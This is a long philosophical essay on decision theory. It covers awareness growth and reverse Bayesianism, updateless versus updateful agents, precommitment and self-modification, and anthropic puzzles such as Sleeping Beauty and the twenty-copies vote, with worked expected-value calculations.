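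But the rule doesn't say how large $x$ should be. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, note that it doesn't fully determine the new probabilities, and they add an assumption to restrict them. The rule doesn't help Alice, because she considered only normal predictors before her awareness grew and so has no ratio to preserve. She could set $p$ at 0.05 and dare, or at 0.5 and swerve, and both would satisfy the rule.

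*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) relaxes Karni and Vierø's original model by allowing a discovery to rule out states that the agent had thought possible. Other critics think that even the ratios between surviving possibilities should sometimes change. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, imagines a guest staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. The guest hears someone singing in the shower and assigns a probability of one half each to the singer being the landlord and the singer being Bob. Bob is the only tenant the guest has thought of, so the probability that the singer is a tenant is also one half. The guest then realizes that the flat may have a second tenant.

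If the guest keeps all the old ratios, "Bob" and "a tenant" must remain equally likely, which leaves a probability of zero for the second tenant. Keeping only the ratios between incompatible propositions gives the same result. "The landlord" and "a tenant" are incompatible and cover every case, so each stays at one half. "The landlord" and "Bob" are also incompatible, so "Bob" stays at one half too, and the second tenant still has a probability of zero.

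Steele and Stefánsson restrict the rule further. Roughly, the ratio between two propositions' probabilities has to stay the same only if the new possibility is incompatible with both propositions or if supposing it true doesn't change the ratio. This restriction gives a sensible answer here, although they didn't design it for cases like this one. Bob and the landlord must remain equally likely, but the probability of "a tenant" can rise. The guest could give each of the three people a probability of 1/3.

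Mahtani then describes a case with the same structure in which that answer looks wrong. You are about to see someone toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You give heads, tails and "lion" a probability of 0.5 each. You then discover that some coins show Stonehenge on the tails side. The restricted rule requires heads and "lion" to remain equally likely, so if you give Stonehenge a probability of 0.2, heads and "lion" each fall to 0.4. But learning about the design of a fair coin gives you no reason to think heads is less likely, so heads should stay at 0.5 and "lion" should fall to 0.3.

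The logical relations are identical in the two cases, so no rule based only on them can get both right. Mahtani concludes that no plausible restriction can make reverse Bayesianism work, and that a model of awareness growth has to include the attitudes an agent is disposed to take towards propositions it hasn't yet considered. Steele and Stefánsson reach the related conclusion that awareness growth can change how an agent understands its old propositions, so there is no general way to separate the probabilities it affects from those it leaves alone.

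### When the old prior loses its authority

Pettigrew adapts six of the usual arguments for conditioning to cases of awareness growth and finds that their conclusions differ. Some place no constraint on the new probabilities. Others require only that the old probabilities be a weighted average of those the agent would adopt under the different ways its awareness might grow. This requirement is very weak, because one can offset any bizarre response to one discovery by imagining an equally bizarre response to another. The remaining arguments, where they apply, require the agent to keep its old probabilities unchanged.

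He thinks this last demand is too strict. Suppose you give "liberal", "centrist" and "conservative" a probability of 1/3 each, because you know nothing about Jan. You then learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. You might reasonably give all four positions a probability of 1/4, because you would have done so had you known of them at the start. But the probability that Jan is some kind of liberal would then rise from 1/3 to 1/2, even though you have learned nothing about her.

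Pettigrew holds that a prior has authority over an agent only as long as the agent continues to see the world through it. Becoming aware of a new possibility often ends this authority, typically because the agent realizes that it would have started from different probabilities had it known of that possibility. Usually only related beliefs are affected. For example, an agent who first learns that leftism exists may change its beliefs about someone's politics, but not its estimate of how many white rhinos remain.

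This is very close to the idea of an open-minded prior, since both depend on what the agent would have believed had it known more at the start. But Pettigrew's argument is for people who think the same evidence can permit more than one set of probabilities. For them, there may be no single value of $p$ that Alice's prior should have had, and swerving and daring could be equally rational for her. Someone who believes that evidence always determines one correct set of probabilities doesn't need a special rule for awareness growth, because they can apply their general rule to the longer list of possibilities.

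Pettigrew also gives a reason not to keep the old probabilities when you add a possibility to the list. If you think Jan has a 1/3 chance each of being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, you should be willing to pay £1 for each of three bets, one on each possibility, that return £3 if they win. You break even if one of the three is true, but lose £3 if Jan is a leftist. Once you have thought of leftists, you can see that these bets might lose you money and can't make you any.

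The argument doesn't easily apply to a closed-minded Alice. She too acts as though the new possibility had a probability of zero, and she crashes if the predictor is crazy. But she gains something because normal predictors swerve for her, whereas Jan's politics don't depend on how anyone bets.

### Leaving room for the unknown

de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that the standard theory needs no amendment. In her example, someone is about to unwrap a book and considers that it might be a novel or a collection of poems. They have never heard of short stories. Most philosophers would say that "short stories" is a new possibility. De Canson says that the person's beliefs already included a catch-all, "something other than a novel or poems". When they learn about short stories, they divide the catch-all into "short stories" and "something else still". On this view all awareness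 growth is refinement, and what increases is the agent's ability to tell possibilities apart.

The usual objection is that nobody can assign a sensible probability to a catch-all, because nobody knows what it contains. De Canson replies that one can know a good deal about a possibility without being able to describe it. If the friend who gave the book loves experimental literature, the book may well be something unfamiliar. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed has grounds to expect that the true theory is one nobody has thought of. Familiar possibilities can also be very hard to weigh, since the recipient may have no idea whether this friend prefers novels or poetry.

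Suppose Alice's prior includes a catch-all, a probability of 0.2 that the predictor is of some type she hasn't thought of. When she thinks of crazy predictors, she can take their probability out of that 0.2 and leave the rest of her prior alone, so $p$ can't exceed 0.2. This limits how much an opponent can alarm her. A reader of the proposal pointed out that the catch-all might also have made her more cautious to begin with. The authors agreed that Alice should have one, but observed that once she thinks of crazy predictors, she still has to decide whether to judge her policy by the old prior or the new one.

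The limit of 0.2 doesn't settle what Alice should do, since her threshold is 0.1. De Canson discusses how to represent awareness growth, but doesn't offer a rule for dividing up the catch-all. To use the catch-all when she first chose a policy, Alice would also need some idea of how each policy would fare against unknown predictors.

In the original story, Alice had no catch-all because she was certain the predictor would swerve. De Canson considers a similar case, in which someone is convinced that every book is either a novel or a collection of poems. She treats it as an example of the familiar problem that the standard theory expects people to recognize every necessary truth.

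### What should she have believed?

Another reader found the idea of a reconstructed prior "fishy". It seems to assume that Alice can remove all her evidence about the world, keep everything she knows by reasoning alone, and work out the probabilities she would have had. Like Soto, the reader doubted that the two kinds of knowledge separate so cleanly. Even if they do, Alice has to assign a probability to crazy predictors while ignoring that one may be driving towards her.

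Macé and colleagues assume some account of how to set a prior over any list of possibilities, and don't offer a method for finding this number themselves. They suggest that an agent might hold general principles for setting priors. The principle of indifference would give normal and crazy predictors a probability of one half each, though they call that example unrealistic. Alice would do better to consider what processes produce the predictors she might meet, including whether evolution could favour a preference for crashing, and estimate how common each type would be. They also mention favouring simple or natural hypotheses, but admit that this will often take too much computation. A third reader doubted that any of these approaches was yet a useful starting point, and thought that researchers should solve the problem of priors first because so much depends on it.

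The difficulty is worse in mathematics, because an agent that comes across a statement and its proof at the same moment has no earlier state of ignorance to go back to. The authors accept that this is a problem but reply that it affects every theory that relies on a prior over mathematical statements, whether or not the agent is open-minded.

This reply is fair but limited. A closed-minded agent also judges policies by a prior, which it may have chosen just as arbitrarily when it knew of fewer possibilities. So the arbitrariness of priors gives Alice no reason to prefer her old one. It does weaken the claim that swerving is optimal, since daring might have been optimal under an equally defensible prior. Macé and colleagues would like to extend their proposal so that an agent could also revisit its commitments when it discovers better principles for setting priors, but they say it isn't clear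 that such principles exist.

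## Updating on everything and committing in advance

If Alice can't defend either her old prior or the one she rebuilt, she could ignore earlier probabilities and choose whatever looks best given everything she now knows. This is the updateful view, and the usual forms of causal and evidential decision theory are updateful. An updateful agent can grant that a policy of paying Omega was worth 4,950 dollars before the toss, and that this was a reason to sign a contract to pay. But once the coin has landed tails, no one receives the prize for heads, and it is too late to sign.

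William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, defends a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of its situation and the outcome of each act should take the act that brings the most utility. His example is a choice between two boxes. Taking Right costs 100 dollars. Taking Left is free, but a predictor has put a bomb in Left if it predicted that the agent would take Right, and it errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Under functional decision theory, an agent that sees a bomb in Left should still take Left, even though it will burn to death.

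This is good advice when judged from before the prediction. A policy of taking Left even on seeing a bomb kills the agent with probability $10^{-24}$ and otherwise costs nothing, while a policy of taking Right costs 100 dollars almost every time. If the agent values its life at $D$ dollars, Left is the better policy when $10^{-24}D<100$, or $D<10^{26}$. Demski replied to MacAskill that an agent who sees the bomb is like a gambler who has lost a bet at those odds and complains that the bet now looks irrational. But unlike the gambler, who has already handed over the stake, the agent can still take Right.

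Following Guaranteed Payoffs can also leave an agent worse off. Another reader of MacAskill's essay brought up a version of Parfit's hitchhiker that involves no chance, because the driver is never wrong about whether the hitchhiker will pay. An agent that follows the principle would keep its money once in town, so the driver leaves the agent in the desert.

### Binding oneself while the matter is open

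The updateful agent's remedy is to bind itself while it is still in the desert. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz calls the corresponding advice uncontroversial: anyone who can commit before the prediction to taking one box should do so. Schwarz uses "committing" to mean turning one's future self into an automaton that executes the plan. The automaton makes no decision, so its behaviour is no evidence that taking one box is rational for someone who is still free to choose.

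That leaves the cases in which the agent did not or could not bind itself. In the comments on MacAskill's essay, one reader remarked that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening their eyes and seeing the bomb. Dai agreed, but imagined the person answering that they never made a binding commitment, so it is now rational to take Right. Dai did not know how to answer this without showing that something is wrong with that kind of selfishness.

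How often an agent can bind itself depends on what counts as binding. A commenter on *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* objects that the hitchhiker story simply assumes that a causal reasoner has no mental act that would bind it. If a firm resolution in the desert would cause the reasoner to pay in town, it will make the resolution, because doing so is worth 999. People do something similar when they tell themselves to get up early and then get up. It is less clear whether they could keep a resolution to take the box with the bomb. One participant in the discussion of that case doubted that anyone could make such a commitment truly binding without technology for rewriting minds.

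### Sophisticated and resolute choice

Philosophers have long studied agents that can foresee abandoning their own plans. This work belongs to the theory of sequential decisions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* covers in its own section. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what it will do at each later point and plans around that, working backwards from the last choice. A *resolute* chooser, which Edward McClennen defended in 1990, picks the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out. A *naive* chooser picks the same plan but drops it when something else looks better.

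Suppose an agent hears on Monday that Omega will toss its coin on Tuesday, and a shop sells a $1,000 device that will force the agent to pay Omega. Omega foresees what each kind of agent will do.

| Chooser | Buys the device | Pays on tails | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | no | no | 0 |
| Sophisticated | yes | yes | 3,950 |
| Sophisticated, with the shop closed | can't | no | 0 |
| Resolute | no | yes | 4,950 |

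The sophisticated chooser would buy the device at any price below 4,950 dollars. If the shop is closed, it earns no more than the naive chooser, but it foresees this and refuses as planned.

Resolute choice comes close to updatelessness but requires an actual plan. In Nesov's story, the agent hears of the game only after the toss, so it has no earlier plan to pay that it could stick to. An updateless agent pays even then, because it follows the plan it would have made. Sylvester Kollin, who co-wrote the open-minded proposal, also finds McClennen's account unclear in places. Sometimes resoluteness seems to be an ability to make commitments in one's own head. That amounts to having a free commitment device, which an updateful agent has no reason to object to. At other times it seems to be a sensitivity to how one arrived at the present choice, which an updateful agent would reject because it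 holds that the past matters only as evidence.

In a 2024 post, Soto called causal and evidential decision theory dynamically unstable because their followers want to commit to paying Omega, but don't pay if they reach the moment uncommitted. Kollin objected that a sophisticated chooser doesn't pay either and is still dynamically consistent, because it never makes a plan that it later fails to follow. Dai thought that Soto meant something else, and that "want to commit" was too vague to express it. A sophisticated chooser might not want a commitment that it knows it won't keep. Dai suggested asking instead whether an agent would keep its decision theory if it could rewrite itself. A sophisticated chooser apparently fails this test before the toss.

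Kollin compared Dai's test to what philosophers call self-recommendation. A theory recommends itself if, by its own standards, it is among the theories one may choose. Kollin agreed that sophisticated choice might undermine itself, but thought this could depend on how one interprets it. Soto then defined a decision theory as dynamically stable if it always prescribes the same actions as its resolute version. Kollin called this a bit question-begging, which is fair because the definition treats any disagreement with resolute choice as instability, and so can't show that the disagreement is a fault.

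Dai's test avoids this problem because the updateful agent prefers another theory by its own standard. Demski and colleagues describe a theory that recommends switching to a different one as "in some sense inconsistent". Sophisticated choice can only be weakly inconsistent, because the agent holds no contradictory beliefs and carries out every plan it has. It only wishes on Monday that it would choose by another rule on Tuesday, and the self-modification argument needed further premises to show that such a wish implies a mistake.

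### The agent that rewrites itself

"Son of X" is the agent that an agent using theory X would turn itself into if it could, so Son of CDT is what a causal decision theorist would become. Garrabrant finds the notion unsatisfying because one has to work out what X would choose to build before knowing what Son of X does, and because someone with a good reason to like the result would probably have given it its own name. A reader replied that anyone who trusts X's decisions should also trust its decision to replace itself.

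*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* describes the rewriting as a commitment about commitments. An agent can't list every problem it will face, so it resolves once to act in each problem as it would have wanted to commit to acting, had it known of the problem when it made the resolution. The successor therefore takes its prior from the moment of rewriting and is updateless only about what was still unknown then.

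Suppose Omega tosses its coin at noon on Tuesday and scans the agent at the same moment to predict what it will do. The agent hears the result at one o'clock. The table shows whether its successor pays on tails, depending on when the agent rewrote itself.

| Time of rewriting | Successor of a causal agent | Successor of an evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven, before the toss | pays | pays |
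| Half past twelve, before the news | refuses | pays |
| Two, after the news | refuses | refuses |

The only relevant change by half past twelve is that Omega has done its scan; the agent still gives heads a probability of one half. Let $q$ be the probability that the scan predicted payment. A causal agent holds $q$ fixed, so it values refusing at $5{,}000q$ dollars and paying at $5{,}000q-50$ dollars, and it builds a successor that refuses. An evidential agent builds a successor that pays if deciding to pay raises $q$ by more than one percentage point. The causal agent would also have built a successor that pays if Omega had waited until one o'clock to scan.

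The successors built at two o'clock won't pay Omega over Tuesday's coin, but they are updateless about everything that happens after they are built. If Omega tosses a new coin on Wednesday and scans them then, they pay. But if Omega comes back every week about Tuesday's coin, the successor built at eleven o'clock pays each time and the ones built at two never do, although by then they all have the same information. For humans, the difference between a causal and an evidential successor is probably slight, because hardly anyone has predicted a person in enough detail before that person made such a commitment.

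Garrabrant applies the idea to calculation as well. When a limited agent chooses the program it will run once it has more computing power, the later agent is Son of X, and it is also exactly what "a version of X that is updateless about mathematics" means. This covers only calculations the agent has not yet done. One commenter pointed out that a successor still ignores any alternative that was no longer open when the agent rewrote itself, so a digit of pi that the agent already knew stays known.

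### The best act and the best policy

The updateful and updateless views may be compatible. MacAskill compares decision theory to chess, where checkmate determines who has won, but a player needs other rules to win, such as not bringing the queen out too early. Likewise, the standard for judging acts may differ from the best procedure for an agent to follow. MacAskill would apply causal decision theory to everything one can evaluate, including acts, dispositions and rules. In a prisoner's dilemma, a rational disposition may then lead someone to cooperate, even though defecting is the rational act.

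On this view, refusing Omega is the best act and paying is the best policy, so the two camps have been answering different questions. Demski describes the difference using single-player games, where the updateless answer is the strategy that is best overall and the causal answer is the one that is best from each point onwards. MacAskill adds that the best theory to have depends on the world one lives in, since someone in a country that burned followers of functional decision theory at the stake should adopt a different theory.

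Anyone who holds this compatibilist view has to specify when they are assessing the disposition. Once the agent has heard "tails", a disposition to pay for this particular coin will only lose it 100 dollars, so by the agent's present probabilities the disposition is bad, just as paying is. To call the disposition rational, a compatibilist must judge it from some earlier standpoint.

Demski's *Coherent Care* (2026) argues that the compatibilist has the wrong idea of a decision problem. For someone giving advice, a problem consists of what the agent believes and the acts open to it, which Demski calls a decision-point. For someone designing agents, it is a situation into which one can put different decision procedures to see how they do. In symbols, a procedure $\delta$ assigns an act to each decision-point, and a decision problem $D$ is a function, possibly a random one,

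$$D:\ \delta\mapsto(u,w),$$

that returns a utility $u$ and a record $w$ of what happened. Along the way, the problem can consult the procedure at several decision-points, as Omega does when it makes a prediction.

Some problems can't contain certain agents, and Demski thinks only the designer's definition can express this. In the Smoking Lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself does no harm. A causal decision theorist would smoke with or without the lesion, and if she knows this about herself, she can't believe that the statistics apply to her. The problem therefore assigns her beliefs that her presence in it makes false. Demski calls a problem calibrated for an agent if the beliefs it assigns to the agent match what happens when that agent is in it. An adviser can't notice the fault in Smoking Lesion because its list of beliefs and acts is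 coherent.

Suppose Omega puts a million dollars in a large transparent box if it predicts that the agent would leave a small box behind even on seeing the large one empty. An adviser who hears that the large box is empty recommends taking the small one, but a designer sees that an agent built to leave the small box gets the million and never sees the large box empty. David Lewis rejected a requirement like calibration because he wanted decision theory to be able to advise people who are partly irrational and don't know themselves well. Demski replies that designers don't introduce flaws on purpose, but admits that real agents can be badly mistaken and that calibration is a placeholder for a proper account of how they learn.

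Calibration also comes in two forms, which favour different answers to Omega. In counterfactual mugging, the agent's procedure has to respond to "tails" both when the coin really falls tails and when it falls heads and Omega works out what the agent would have done. The first form checks the agent's certainty of tails against only the worlds in which tails occurs, where it is correct. The second checks it against every occasion on which the procedure is consulted in that state of belief. The coin fell heads on half of those occasions, so a calibrated agent has to give tails even odds. If it cares about the money its real self receives, even an updateful agent then values paying at 4,950 dollars, and it pays. Demski prefers the first form because it covers more problems, and the updateless policy does best under that form. But Demski is open to the possibility that both forms can express the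 same problems.

The argument also assumes that we should rate procedures by their average result over the whole problem. A compatibilist already rates dispositions this way, and only denies that the rating determines which act is rational. So the argument may show that designers should build updateless agents, but it doesn't refute the compatibilist. Demski also acknowledges that a decision problem doesn't specify which prior an updateless procedure should use, so no single updateless procedure is best for every problem. A causal or evidential agent, by contrast, needs only its present beliefs (and, if it is causal, some information about causes).

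Demski has another argument that does challenge the compatibilist's denial. An agent in nature is a collection of parts and decisions that serve common purposes, as a heart pumps blood for an animal that searches for food. Advice that sets an agent's decisions against each other fails to treat them as the decisions of one agent. As a possible test, Demski asks whether some other set of decisions would be better when judged from every decision-point in the problem.

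In the ordinary mugging, this test does not require the agent to pay, because Omega asks for money only when the coin lands tails, and at that point refusing is better. But suppose Omega runs two games on the same toss, with opposite winning sides. An updateful agent fails the test here because it refuses to pay in both games, although paying in both would leave it better off however the coin landed. So the argument counts against updating when all the agent's possible selves could gain, but it does not show that the agent must pay Omega in general.

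Demski accepts that an agent might refuse Omega because it wants money only in the real world. The result of the coin flip then helps determine what the agent cares about. An agent that treats every fact this way is fully updateful, and one that is certain of its values is fully updateless. Demski has not fully worked out the idea, but it would make the scope of updatelessness depend on an agent's values.

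### What the reason for being updateless implies

*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* reaches a similar result by asking why someone who isn't already updateless would want to act that way. By definition, the updateless act can look bad from the agent's present perspective, so the agent needs a reason that doesn't presuppose updatelessness. The essay considers four such reasons, which support different behaviour when the agent had no chance to commit in advance or has long known the mathematical fact that Omega uses.

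| Reason | Pays on a coin without an earlier chance to commit | Pays on a digit of pi it has always known |
|---|---|---|
| It made a general commitment at some time | no | no |
| It cares what happens in other possible worlds | yes | only if it cares about impossible worlds |
| It may be inside Omega's simulation | yes | unclear |
| It rejects every updateful theory | depends on its prior | depends on its prior |

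The general commitment is the rewriting that produces Son of X, which *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* describes as relatively unproblematic. The commitment can cover a digit of pi that the agent hadn't calculated when it made the commitment, but it can't cover any fact the agent already knew.

An agent that cares about other possible worlds needs no earlier commitment to pay, as long as it gives enough probability to there being a world where it sees the coin land the other way and thinks its choice here indicates what happens there. An ordinary causal agent can't use this reason, since its payment has no effect on another world. The reason also doesn't extend easily to mathematics, because no possible world contains a different digit of pi. One commenter suggested getting round this through an intermediary that doesn't know the digit. An agent that knows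 the digit is odd might have no interest in a counterpart that knows it is even, but it could still cooperate with the intermediary, which has to take both of them into account.

Even a causal reasoner may pay if it suspects it is in a simulation, but only because it is then unsure where it is. This raises the separate question of whether an agent should update on its location. According to the essay, dissatisfaction with how updateful theories handle that question is the most compelling motive for rejecting them all. Someone who rejects them still has to choose a prior. The usual criterion, that a theory should win, can't settle which one, because an agent that pays on a digit it knows to be even wins by one standard and loses by another.

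Kollin asked Soto whether dynamic instability is a problem "normatively speaking". Its importance may depend on whether the question is what it is rational to do, what kind of agent to build, or what agents will become. Someone who already knows that the coin fell tails may have no reason to pay, but a designer who hasn't seen the coin has good reason to build a machine that will. That machine treats as unknown whatever the designer didn't know when building it. MacAskill expects the best program for an AI to be messier than any standard theory, and to depend on the AI's computing power and on particular facts about the world.

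The kinds of agents that exist in the future will depend partly on which ones survive. Soto compares a fully updateless agent to a gambler who maximizes expected wealth, and who therefore wins enormously in a few worlds and loses heavily in the rest. Gamblers who limit their stakes tend to last longer, and updateful agents might outlast updateless ones for the same reason. But other agents can exploit an updateful agent because it adjusts to whatever they do, and it might lose most of its resources that way. Soto doesn't know which effect would be larger.

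## Whether to update on facts about oneself

An agent can know everything about a world that contains copies of it and still not know which copy it is. Yudkowsky devised a dilemma in which an agent that updates on this kind of fact goes against its own earlier plan.

### Twenty copies and one vote

An experimenter picks a binary digit of pi that the agent hasn't calculated, calling 1 "heads" and 0 "tails", then puts the agent to sleep and makes twenty copies of it. Some copies wake in green rooms and the rest in red ones. The experimenter asks every copy in a green room whether to give 1 dollar to each green-room copy and take 3 dollars from each red-room copy. The transfer goes ahead only if they all say yes. The agent cares equally about all its copies.

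| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Copies in green rooms | 18 | 2 |
| Copies in red rooms | 2 | 18 |
| Total effect of the transfer | 18 − 6 = 12 | 2 − 54 = −52 |

Before going to sleep, the agent values a policy of saying yes at

$$0.5\times 12-0.5\times 52=-20.$$

A copy that wakes in a green room and updates on this gives heads a probability of 0.9, since nine times as many copies wake in green rooms on heads. It values a yes at

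$$0.9\times 12-0.1\times 52=5.60.$$

The agent therefore wants its copies to refuse, but each green-room copy that updates wants to accept. The conflict doesn't depend on how the copies feel about each other. Yudkowsky finds the same conflict in agents that care only about paperclips, when a unanimous yes creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. The expected value of saying yes is −1 paperclip before updating and +0.6 after. He took the dilemma as evidence that an agent able to rewrite itself would stop updating on which copy it is.

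A reader then proposed a version of the problem without copies. Twenty people each draw a marble from a bucket that holds either 18 green and 2 red marbles or 2 green and 18 red, and those with green marbles vote on the same transfer. The numbers are unchanged, but anyone who draws a green marble should plainly be 90 per cent sure that most of the marbles are green. So the conflict can't come from confusion about personal identity.

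It comes from counting the whole transfer as the result of each person's vote. Another commenter pointed out that the updated sum would be right if each green-room copy played a separate game for the full stakes. There would then be 18 games on heads and 2 on tails, and a policy of accepting would be worth 56 dollars beforehand. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that each voter take only a share of the responsibility, one eighteenth on heads and one half on tails. That gives

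$$0.9\times\tfrac{12}{18}-0.1\times\tfrac{52}{2}=-2,$$

so the voter refuses even after updating. Yudkowsky disliked this, but he also disliked where a ban on such updates seemed to lead. A large enough universe may contain many Boltzmann brains, which form by chance out of random matter and have false memories. An agent that can't treat its own orderly experience as evidence seems to have no grounds for denying that it is one.

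An updateless agent avoids the question by identifying itself with its algorithm, so it never needs a probability of being one copy or another. The same algorithm runs in every room, and its output for "green" determines every vote. It therefore compares an expected value of minus 20 for "yes" with zero for "no", and answers no. Dai gives a similar answer about Boltzmann brains. Such an agent is both a Boltzmann brain and an ordinary one, but nearly all the good it can do by choosing well is near the ordinary ones.

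The agent still has to decide how much each copy matters. Suppose a coin toss creates one copy of the agent on heads and two on tails, and each copy may take a bet that wins $w$ dollars on heads and loses 1 dollar on tails. An agent that adds up its copies' winnings accepts if $w$ is above 2, as if heads had a probability of one third. An agent that averages them accepts if $w$ is above 1, as if the probability were one half. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai observes that updateless decision theory turns rival views about probability into different preferences. He doubts whether that is right and asks where the preferences would come from.

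### Counting an awakening twice

Philosophers usually discuss these probabilities through the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. "Thirders" hold that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3, because two of the three possible awakenings follow tails. "Halfers" think the probability should stay at 1/2.

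Suppose that at each waking Beauty may take a bet that wins 1 dollar if the coin landed tails and loses $L$ dollars if it landed heads. A thirder who follows evidential decision theory gives tails a probability of 2/3. She also counts two wins on tails, because her choice today tells her what she chooses on the other day. She therefore accepts if

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 2-\tfrac{1}{3}L>0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad L<4.$$

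On Sunday, a policy of accepting had an expected value of $\tfrac12\times 2-\tfrac12 L$, so she would have wanted to accept only if $L$ was below 2. She has counted the extra awakening twice, in her probabilities and in her winnings, just as the bettors with calculators counted their displays twice. The table gives the highest $L$ that each kind of Beauty accepts.

| | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
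|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 1 | 2 |
| Thirder | 2 | 4 |

Two of these combinations match Sunday's limit, and each has defenders. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) proves that a causal thirder does as well as possible by Sunday's standard if the game is additive, meaning that her total winnings are the sum of what each awakening contributes. The green-room vote isn't additive, because a single no cancels the whole transfer. A causal voter who expects all the others to say yes still values her own yes at $5.60, so this remedy fails there.

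The other remedy is to follow evidential decision theory and remain a halfer. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock constructed a Dutch book against halfers, a set of bets that someone accepts one at a time and that together guarantee a loss. Draper and Pust noticed that it doesn't work on halfers who follow evidential decision theory. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer on these grounds, arguing that causal decision theory is unsuitable for the problem.

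However, evidential halfers can also be Dutch-booked. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2017) does this using awakenings that differ only in some irrelevant detail. In a simple case, Beauty sees a red light on one day and a blue light on the other if the coin lands tails, in random order. On heads, she sees one colour, chosen at random. She is therefore certain to see red at some point on tails, but has only an even chance of seeing it on heads. So even a halfer who rules out only the worlds where Beauty never sees red gives tails a probability of 2/3 on seeing it. If she expects to choose the same way on seeing blue, she again counts two wins and accepts any $L$ below 4.

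Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, changes Beauty's aim instead. He calls it an error to assume that she should maximize the expected value of her bets. He finds that if she follows a betting strategy that is optimal in the long run, the bets that look best on Sunday also look best when she wakes. A thirder who follows this strategy avoids Dutch books that unfold over time, but a halfer who follows it doesn't.

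### DiGiovanni's defence of updating

Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) defends the combination that accepts odds of four to one. He grants that it leads to a Dutch book. In the version he takes from the philosopher Rachael Briggs, with the small adjustable amount set at 1 dollar, Beauty is offered one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes.

| | Heads | Tails |
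|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +17 | −14 |
| Waking bets | −19 | 2 × 6 = +12 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Sunday's bet is worth 1.50 dollars to anyone who thinks the coin is fair. When she wakes, the evidential thirder values the other bet at $\tfrac13\times(-19)+\tfrac23\times 12\approx 1.67$ dollars. She accepts both bets and loses 2 dollars whether the coin landed heads or tails.

DiGiovanni replies that if she can commit herself on Sunday, she commits to taking only the first bet, and nobody exploits her. If she can't, he thinks she should use her new probabilities to choose when she wakes, just as an agent that had no chance to commit before a counterfactual mugging may refuse to pay.

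Unlike that agent, Beauty was present on Sunday, but foresight alone wouldn't have prevented her loss. If she knows that she will take the waking bets, she expects to lose $3.50 on them, and adding Sunday's bet reduces her expected loss to $2. She loses only because she can't commit in advance to how she will bet. DiGiovanni's reply is therefore the usual updateful one, and it works equally well for awakenings and coins.

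DiGiovanni's more distinctive argument is that it would be ad hoc for Beauty to change her probabilities to avoid double counting. Double counting occurs only if she follows evidential decision theory and cares about her winnings on the other day, so her view of how the coin fell would have to depend on her theory of choice and on how selfish she is. Someone undecided between causal and evidential decision theory would have to adjust their beliefs to match. DiGiovanni cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is surprised that people contort their beliefs to bet a certain way when they could just bet that way.

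This is persuasive as an objection to choosing beliefs by their betting results. It doesn't establish that Beauty should update, and DiGiovanni offers a separate argument for that. Let $n(w)$ be the number of observers in a world $w$, and $n_x(w)$ the number who observe $x$. If I am equally likely to be any of them, then

$$P(\text{I observe }x\mid w)=P(\text{I exist}\mid w)\,\frac{n_x(w)}{n(w)}.$$

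If my chance of existing grows in proportion to $n(w)$, that total cancels out and only $n_x(w)$ matters. Beauty is then a thirder if each awakening counts as an observer. If I was certain to exist in any suitable world, only the fraction $n_x(w)/n(w)$ matters, and Beauty is a halfer if there are no other observers. One commenter objected that DiGiovanni simply assumes that "I" might have been any observer. DiGiovanni calls the assumption plausible but has some sympathy for the rival view that I could only have been the person I am.

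He also argues that refusing to update can fail by the standard of Sunday's plan. Ten people enter a room. On heads, one of them at random gets a red jacket, and on tails all ten do. Each person in red may take a bet that wins 5 dollars on heads and loses 1 on tails. Someone who doesn't update on the jacket, and considers only their own winnings, values the bet at 2 dollars. Before the toss, a policy of accepting was worth

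$$0.5\times 0.1\times 5-0.5\times 1=-0.25$$

dollars to each person. Someone who gives tails odds of ten to one on seeing the jacket would refuse. A person who neither updates nor counts the others hasn't double counted, but has failed to count the extra jackets even once.

A harder case for DiGiovanni involves an agent that can copy itself and cares only about how much money a charity receives. It can donate 10 dollars now or spend them on a ticket with a 1 per cent chance of winning 100 for the charity. It could also resolve to make 1,000 copies of itself in its present state of mind if the ticket wins. If it follows this plan and updates as a thirder would, it gives winning a probability of

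$$\frac{0.01\times 1001}{0.01\times 1001+0.99\times 1}=0.91.$$

The agent therefore expects to raise 91 dollars and buys the ticket, although the plan was worth 1 dollar before the update. DiGiovanni accepts that such attempts to manage one's own evidence look strange, but thinks they create no new kind of problem for evidential decision theory, which already recommends paying in XOR blackmail. An agent can commit in advance not to pay there, and it could do the same with the lottery if it thinks of the plan in time.

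### Where selfish values fit

A policy that is best for all the copies together may be bad for the one that carries it out. In the comments on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, Dai and DiGiovanni discussed whether an agent should care about that. Dai thinks that indexical values, which refer to whoever holds them, as "my comfort" does, are not reflectively consistent. In one example, an egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 for the other copy. Beforehand, the egoist expects 0.5 units if the chooser is selfish and 1 unit if it is generous, so it wants the chooser to be generous. Once the copies exist, a chooser with the same selfish values takes the 1 unit, so the egoist would make itself less selfish before being copied.

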